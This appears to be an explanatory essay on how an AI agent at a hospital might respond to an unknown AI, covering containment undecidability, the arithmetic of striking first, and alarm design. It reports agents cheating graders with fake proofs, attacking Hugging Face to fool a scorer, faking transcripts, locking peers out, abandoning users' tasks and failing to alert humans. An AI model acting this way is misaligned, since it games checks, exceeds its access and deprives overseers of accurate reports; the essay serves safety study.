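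If the agent stays silent, it loses the help of a stranger that probably means well. It might also ignore a true warning about a second fault, and it learns nothing that would raise or lower its 5% estimate.

Suppose a hostile stranger gets no reply from one agent in the hospital group, then tries ten others, each with a 5% chance of granting it access. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is about 40%. The first agent may have followed every rule and still left the group exposed because it told nobody about the contact.

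### Whether anyone can tell that a program is harmful

Anyone who wants to restrain the stranger should first find out whether it is dangerous. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, proved that no general procedure can decide this for every program. Their proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The proof then goes as follows:

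1. Suppose someone had a checker that could always tell whether a program would harm people.
2. Take any program and input. Write a second program that runs the first one in isolation and, if it ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The second program does harm only if the first one stops.
4. The checker's verdict on the second program would therefore reveal whether the first one stops. Since no procedure can do this for every program, the checker cannot exist.

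For example, a program might search for a counterexample to an unproved mathematical conjecture and delete the hospital's records if it found one. A checker that could always classify such programs would settle every conjecture of this kind.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, so checking it would be as hard as checking every program. They define containment as stopping it whenever it would do harm and letting it act otherwise. They conclude that no procedure can do this perfectly, but accept that an approximate one might have a very small error rate.

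The theorem doesn't rule out determining whether a particular program is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, whose behaviour anyone can predict. Likewise, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. CSER adds that engineers could build a very capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, though its behaviour might still be hard to predict in practice.

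In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with a puzzle about very simple computers called five-state Turing machines, which asks which of them does the most before it stops. They reported that about 40 of these machines remained unresolved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled the question with a computer-checked proof covering 181,385,789 machines. Of those that stop, the longest-running takes 47,176,870 steps. No method works for machines of every size, but theirs worked for this one. A modern AI is vastly more complicated, so this result is weak evidence of how hard it would be to check the stranger.

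Others disagree about how far the impossibility extends. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that Rice's theorem, which generalises Turing's result and which Alfonseca and colleagues also invoke, doesn't in general settle whether people can decide if a machine is contained or moral. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI for alignment. They conclude that developers should build a guarantee of alignment into an AI's design, which doesn't help an agent that meets a finished system.

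The theorem has limited relevance to the hospital, because the agent doesn't have the stranger's code and couldn't use a perfect checker even if one existed. The agent can also avoid the problem by running nothing the stranger supplies. The hospital then loses the use of harmless programs, but the agent doesn't have to decide which programs are harmful. Using force, by contrast, requires deciding that this particular stranger is dangerous enough to attack.

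### The case for striking first

The argument for early force is that a hostile AI may become harder to stop as it grows stronger. Loeb recommends observation first, but ends by comparing an encounter with alien AI to a gunfight in which the survivor might be whoever draws first.

Let *p* be the chance that the stranger is hostile, *s* the chance that an attack stops it, *L* the loss this would prevent, and *M* the loss from attacking a harmless system. Ignoring retaliation, an attack is better than doing nothing only if

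*p* × *s* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *M*

Suppose a hostile unknown AI would eventually do 1,000 units of damage, an attack has a 20% chance of stopping it, and attacking a harmless system loses the hospital 50 units in legal claims and broken services. At a 5% chance of hostility, the expected gain from attacking is 10 and the expected loss is 47.5. The chance of hostility would have to exceed 20% for an attack to be worthwhile. If an attack always worked, the expected gain at a 5% chance of hostility would be 50, slightly more than the expected loss. The case for force is therefore strongest when the attacker is almost certain to win, which is unlikely against a far more capable opponent.

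The calculation also assumes that a hostile stranger left alone would do as much damage as one with full access to the hospital. If it would instead do the 20 units of damage given in the table, even a perfect attack would prevent an expected loss of only 1 unit.

The risk of retaliation makes force even less attractive. If a failed attack led a hostile stranger to do another 500 units of damage, the expected loss would rise by 20, to 67.5. An attack could also turn a trader that meant no harm into an enemy.

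Governments have far more power than a scheduling agent, but they also lack a reliable way to stop a rogue AI. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) assessed three options that the United States might attempt alone at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe: disabling electronics over wide areas, shutting down the internet, and sending other AI programs against it. Vermeer found that none was likely to be reliable. The first two would badly damage systems that people depend on, and other countries might mistake the first for a nuclear attack and respond in kind. The third might create another AI that people couldn't control.

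Vermeer concluded that prevention matters most and that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis. The paper left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which might work against an AI that hadn't spread. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that AI companies were building emergency shutdowns but that researchers didn't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

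### Mistaken identity and missing authority

An attacker also has to find the right target. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to establish who was responsible before they could shape an international response. The hospital's agent would have much less information than those officials. If the stranger was sending its messages through another hospital's computers, an attack on the apparent source would hit that hospital instead of the stranger.

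Even a correct identification wouldn't give the agent the right to attack. The hospital asked it to schedule staff and patients, and people who can be held accountable should decide whether to damage someone else's system. The Claude models that broke into real systems during hacking exercises show how badly an agent can misjudge what its task allows.

The agent can still defend the hospital's own systems within its permissions. Blocking the stranger's messages or cancelling a password it has obtained limits the hospital's exposure, and staff can reverse either step if the stranger turns out to be harmless.

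### Three agents with incompatible tasks

An Anthropic experiment shows how easily a conflict can start by mistake. Three copies of a model each translated the same program into a different language. Each copy worked on its own virtual machine, and the program ran on a fourth. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and watched for four hours to see how the agents treated one another.

An episode counted as settled by force if one of the three agents locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly reached an outcome within two hours.

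In many of the truces, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to intervene. If one of these agents had attacked first, it would have been attacking a colleague that had been given a different task.

However, more capable models were not always less forceful. Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before making peace, and the 98% figure includes episodes in which an agent used force and later reversed it. Mythos Preview considered revoking the other agents' access despite recognising that this might harm "real colleagues". Anthropic concluded that skill at carrying out tasks is separate from willingness to cooperate, and that more capable models can take forceful action faster.

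Agents can also exceed their authority by settling a conflict peacefully. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour its own version. The losing agents then abandoned their users' tasks without asking the users.

These agents were equals. They ran the same model and could disrupt one another's work, so each had a reason to want a truce. The hospital's agent could make the same mistake about the stranger's motives, but it couldn't count on the same outcome. If it started a fight with a far more capable system, it could apologise and undo its own actions, but it couldn't make the other system stop.

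## Raising the alarm with humans

An agent that closes the channel without telling anyone leaves the rest of the hospital group exposed. If it also tells a person, staff can warn the group's other agents, ask the software supplier whether the offer is genuine, and accept a good repair after checking it. This works only if people read the agent's reports and can act on them.

### From first contact to a response

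An alarm helps only if five things happen:

1. The agent notices that there is something to report. The hospital's agent has to recognise that it is dealing with an unknown AI and not with a patient or the supplier's support desk.
2. It decides to report, instead of treating the matter as outside its job.
3. It has a channel that reaches a person on duty, and the stranger can't block that channel.
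4. The person believes the report enough to look into it.
5. Someone acts before the harm happens.

If each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Making one step perfect would raise that to only 41%, and if any step always fails, the whole sequence always fails.

An unknown AI that controls the booking system can delete any message that passes through it, so the aligned AI should alert humans by a separate route, such as a pager.

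*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing incident reports don't explain what went wrong with an agent, because they rely largely on public data and leave out sensitive material such as the agent's reasoning and browsing history. The hospital's agent should therefore tell staff when the stranger made contact, what the stranger asked for, what the agent has already done or granted, and where to find the stored messages.

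### Reporting before replying

The agent should send its report before it answers the stranger. If the stranger had a 10% chance of talking the agent out of reporting in each exchange, there would be a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that five exchanges would prevent the report. If the agent reports first, the stranger may still persuade it of other things, but a person will already know about the contact. The hospital should let the agent add to a report but not withdraw it, because otherwise the stranger could persuade the agent to cancel it.

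An agent also has less to hide at the start of a conversation. Ash, the agent that handed over nine unrelated emails, would have had to report its own mistakes by the end. An agent that has learned to avoid looking like a failure might hesitate to do that, though this is conjecture.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that considered running unauthorised code on another company's systems, recognised that its task didn't cover this, and paused. Another agent then pressured it by writing "GO" and setting a six-minute deadline. The first agent should have contacted a person when it paused.

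Reporting first doesn't protect an agent that the unknown AI's opening message has already persuaded. Software outside the model could automatically notify humans whenever an unidentified AI makes contact, before the model reads anything. But most of those notices would be about harmless systems.

### How many alarms are false

Suppose the agents in a large network of hospitals meet 10,000 unknown systems a day, and 10 of them (0.1%) are hostile. This rate is far below the 5% for the stranger because most unknown systems are ordinary booking agents that offer nothing and ask for no special access. If the hospitals' agents report 90% of the hostile systems and mistakenly report 2% of the harmless ones, staff receive 9 true reports and about 200 false ones (9,990 × 0.02), so only about 4% of the reports are true.

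| Change to the system | True reports | False reports | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| Agents detect 99% of hostile systems | 9.9 | 200 | 5% |
| Agents wrongly report only 0.2% of harmless systems | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| A second check passes on 90% of true reports and 10% of false ones | 8.1 | 20 | 29% |

Better detection barely changes the proportion of reports that are false alarms, because nearly all reports come from the harmless majority of cases. Lowering the false alarm rate changes it much more. The second check works this well only if its mistakes are unrelated to the first agent's, which is unlikely if both run on the same model.

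Reviewing 209 reports a day at ten minutes each would take about 35 hours of staff time. Staff who find 22 false alarms for every true one may also start to skim the reports.

The reports could still be worth reading. In the hospital's payoff table, reporting a hostile stranger instead of silently containing it saves 10 units. With 9 true reports in 209, the average report saves about 0.43 units, which could justify a ten-minute check but not shutting down the booking system for a day. Staff should therefore start with a small, reversible step, such as keeping the channel closed while they look at the request.

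A capable unknown AI could also provoke false alarms to hide what it is doing. If it provoked 1,000 more, the share of true reports would fall below 1%. Software can limit the damage by grouping reports about similar requests, so that 1,000 requests for the same records appear as one item.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of agents saw something they could have reported to a person, and none did. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers July 7 to 13 and draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

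OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and intended each to work alone. Many of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

On July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a shared software store, where others could see it. About 1,200 agents came to use the store as an unsanctioned message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 95% of the agents in the later attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

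Within hours, the agents could work out the correct answer to any task, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have passed by handing in the answers. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how it worked.

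About 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined.

A few agents had made themselves coordinators, and others deferred to them. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents METR sampled had received work traceable to that coordinator. Coordinators and their recruiters also pressed agents to risk failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. One agent that had promised to do so reasoned, "We should obey collective." It later tried to delay, but apparently gave in after another agent urged it to keep its promise.

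One agent refused to take part in the attack after recognising it as malicious. Others objected only to particular steps. For example, one agent asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner from an account it had no right to use. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. The second agent had itself found the login credentials that helped start the attack.

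Most of the agents ran on the same model, so none was far more capable than the rest, but the collective was stronger than any one of them. METR judged that it reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. An agent that found the board late was therefore in a position somewhat like the hospital agent's, because it met something that knew more, had far more resources and already had a plan. Unlike the stranger, the collective didn't hide its aims.

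In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson concludes from this and two other incidents that the safety properties of individual agents often don't carry over to groups.

### Why no agent told a person

METR had GPT-5.6 Sol search all the transcripts for agents that tried to alert humans or considered it. The search returned ten results, of which three to six were genuine. None of those agents alerted anyone.

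The agents noticed problems but failed to report them to humans. One saw exposed credentials and decided that reporting them wasn't its task. Another recognised a serious security breach and reasoned, "We can notify? No user." Agents that saw no way to reach a person did not try to find a way. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, treating the group that was causing the problem as the authority to report to. One of these called for urgent containment after it found a private key in some logs.

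The agents had less trouble noticing that something was wrong. Many acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and one explained why it would carry on anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

These reasons come from a handful of transcripts summarised by GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI that had itself played a small part in the incident. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. But even if it missed nine in ten of the agents that considered alerting a person, they would still be fewer than 5% of all the agents.

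Another likely reason is that most of these agents were cheating too, so a report would have exposed the agent that sent it. The hospital's agent would not have this reason to stay silent if it reported before making any concessions.

The agents were also running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Krishnan (2026) notes in *How to control an agent swarm* that adding ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt made the model more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside its task. This is good evidence that ordinary deployments are less dangerous, but it doesn't measure whether the agents would have reported others.

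People had missed warnings too. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who responded to a security incident on July 5 didn't know about the board or understand its significance. Staff rebuilt the software store, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new board by July 8.

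On July 11, the agents took about twelve hours to go from reading files on a Hugging Face server to running their own commands there. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, six days after Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. If an agent had alerted a person on July 10, when the stolen access was first available on the board, OpenAI could have had nine more days to respond. But someone would have had to understand the report, which had not happened in May.

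This account of the human response comes from OpenAI itself. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the independent investigators had agreed not to assess the company's safeguards.

### Whistleblowers with nobody listening

Agents sometimes protest without being asked. Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026) describes 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents that worked on 71 mathematical problems in Lean. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, says the researchers told the agents that their proofs must be genuine and that cheating would earn zero credit. The agents had a public message board, private messages, a library that displayed every accepted proof, and a private tool for reporting bugs and grievances.

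After about an hour, the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the group had used fake proofs to pass the other 34.

Nine of the 100 agents ignored the rule against cheating, and another five hesitated before cheating. Twenty-four acted as whistleblowers, refusing to cheat and protesting. The other 62 never noticed. Of the 38 that did, 63% objected.

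One whistleblower examined the library, warned three other agents, filed formal complaints and stopped work until someone restored fair rules. Another tested the flaw, declined to use it, posted a public warning, reported the bug and quit. Several whistleblowers proposed technical fixes.

None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody was monitoring the feedback tool, and the researchers read the complaints only after the run, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The agents also couldn't remove a fake proof or penalise whoever had submitted it. The researchers called it "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity," according to the technology site tbreak.

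The lack of enforcement also encouraged more cheating. One agent that had hesitated saw fake proofs passing and decided the warning about zero credit was a bluff. Similarly, if a hospital never answers reports from an agent that learns from experience, the agent could learn to stop sending them.

### What differed between the two cases

| | OpenAI's agents | Google DeepMind's agents |
|---|---|---|
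| Communication | Improvised and unauthorised | Supplied by the researchers and largely public |
| Route to humans | None that the agents saw | A feedback tool that nobody monitored |
| Tasks | Often impossible | Ranged from simple to unsolved |
| Effect of one agent's cheating on others | Could help them cheat too | Took away problems they could have solved |
| Time | Several days | About an hour and a half |
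| Response | Three to six of about 1,300 considered alerting humans | 24 of 100 refused and protested |

Any of these differences, or the models' training, could have affected how many agents spoke up, and nobody has varied them one at a time. The Next Web reports that the same behaviour appeared in independent runs of the DeepMind experiment, so it wasn't a fluke, but repeating the set-up can't show which part of it mattered.

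The agents may have reported cheating because the feedback tool gave them a way to reach humans and implied that reporting was part of their job. Competition may also have motivated them, because each problem closed once an agent had submitted an accepted proof, so honest agents lost out to cheats. On OpenAI's board, by contrast, a new way to cheat could benefit everyone.

Open channels may have mattered too. According to tbreak, the DeepMind researchers contrast their open channels with recent cases in which agents coordinated through hidden channels and few objected. Honest agents could find the fake proofs in the same library through which they spread.

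The two response rates are not directly comparable. DeepMind's whistleblowers include agents that warned only their peers or went on strike, while METR searched for attempts to reach humans.

A reporting tool takes little to set up, so the hospital can supply one without waiting for a proven cause. The hospital should name the tool in the agent's instructions and assign someone to read the reports.

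### A duty to report

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should report any rogue behaviour it knows of, whether its own or another AI's, to the relevant principals, even if they haven't asked. Going rogue here means acting in ways that people cannot correct or control, especially to gain power. OpenAI's Model Spec includes a similar duty.

Such a duty means an agent can't excuse itself by saying that reporting isn't its task, but it doesn't give the agent a way to report. It may also be too narrow for the hospital. An unknown AI that offers a repair and asks for access hasn't obviously gone rogue, so an agent could reasonably decide that there is nothing to report. The hospital should add a simpler rule that agents must report any unidentified AI that asks for access, whatever its intentions appear to be.

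Reminders might help an agent follow the rule. In August 2026, Krishnan raised whistleblowing and "civic reminders" as ways to control groups of agents. No one knows whether a prompt to report would have worked on the agents that attacked Hugging Face. METR couldn't test such a prompt on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

Other prompts have had mixed results. Fourteen of the 100 agents cheated despite DeepMind's instruction not to. In Anthropic's replays of its own incidents, reminders about which systems were permitted worked much better immediately before an action than a few turns earlier. The hospital could therefore put its reminder beside each message from an unidentified AI, rather than rely on the agent's general instructions.

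### False accusations, outsiders and slow humans

An agent that reports unknown AIs will mostly report harmless ones. Even if 5% were hostile, 19 reports in 20 would concern a harmless system, whose operator could lose business if the hospital treated each report as proof of hostility. The agent should therefore report what happened without calling the unknown AI hostile, and staff should investigate before they tell anyone else to block it.

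The hospital's agent could also accuse the wrong party. A hostile stranger might use the software supplier's name to get the supplier blamed. In the July incident, one agent impersonated another by accident and triggered an action it hadn't intended. Some agents then began signing their messages, but METR found one that appeared to trust a signature without checking it. The hospital's agent should state who the stranger claimed to be separately from what the agent itself has verified.

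The agent's records may not be enough to establish what happened. During the July incident, agents found ways to make their transcripts show false results, and METR found small tests of this in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The hospital should keep its evidence somewhere that neither the agent nor the unknown AI can edit.

A duty to report might also lead an agent to contact the police, journalists or another company on its own initiative. It could disclose patients' records or spread a mistaken accusation before anyone at the hospital had seen it. Reporting to its principals instead avoids most of this danger. Anthropic's constitution largely rules out unauthorised whistleblowing to outsiders for now, because Anthropic doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough and society has not yet prepared for it.

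That leaves the agent with no one else to contact if its principals ignore it. The hospital can prevent this by naming in advance a second person to contact if the first doesn't respond within, say, 15 minutes. The agent can then escalate without deciding for itself whom to tell.

People may respond too slowly. Someone who read DeepMind's feedback once an hour could easily have missed all 27 minutes of cheating. The best solution is to make the unknown AI wait too. The agent can close the channel when it sends the report, and the hospital's software can block any new access until a person answers. This block should not affect ordinary bookings, or an unknown AI could halt them by sending suspicious messages.

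A late alarm can still protect others. Suppose, as before, that a hostile stranger tries ten more agents in the hospital group, each with a 5% chance of granting it access. If staff warn the group after the stranger has tried three agents, and the warning stops the other seven from granting access, the chance that at least one agent grants it falls from 40% to 14%.

A stranger might also disable the agent before it can report. The agent can guard against this by sending staff a short routine message every few minutes, so that they notice when the messages stop. Agents on the July message board used the same method to find out when their computers had reset.

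### What the alarm is worth to the hospital

With the payoffs in the hospital's table, the expected value of raising the alarm and waiting is

0.70 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.05 × (−10) = 2.8 − 0.5 = 2.3

Silent containment, the next best of the four responses, scored −1. It wouldn't do better than an alarm that staff read, whatever the chance of hostility, because the alarm does at least as well with every kind of stranger.

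This assumes that someone reads the alarm. If nobody does, the hospital is as exposed as it would be under silent containment, which is worth −1. Suppose it also loses 1 unit because the agent puts off other work while it waits for an answer, for a total of −2. If *r* is the chance that someone reads the alarm, raising it is at least as good as silence when

2.3*r* − 2(1 − *r*) ≥ −1

so *r* must be at least about 23%. To match the 0.8 from offering the stranger a test copy of the software, *r* would have to be about 65%. But the agent can report first and offer the test copy later, if staff agree.

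If the agent carries on with its other work while it waits, sending an alarm that no one reads is no worse than sending none. Any chance that someone will read it, however small, therefore makes it worth sending.

False alarms make the threshold harder to reach. If the alarm is one of 209 reports that day and staff choose which to read at random, they have to read about 49 to have a 23% chance of seeing it. At ten minutes each, that would take one person roughly a working day.

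Although the hospital can only guess how likely an unknown AI is to be hostile, it can measure how often staff read an alarm. It could send unannounced test alarms, including at night and on weekends, and count the replies. If staff answer only two in ten, the hospital should fix the alarm channel before relying on its agent to use it.
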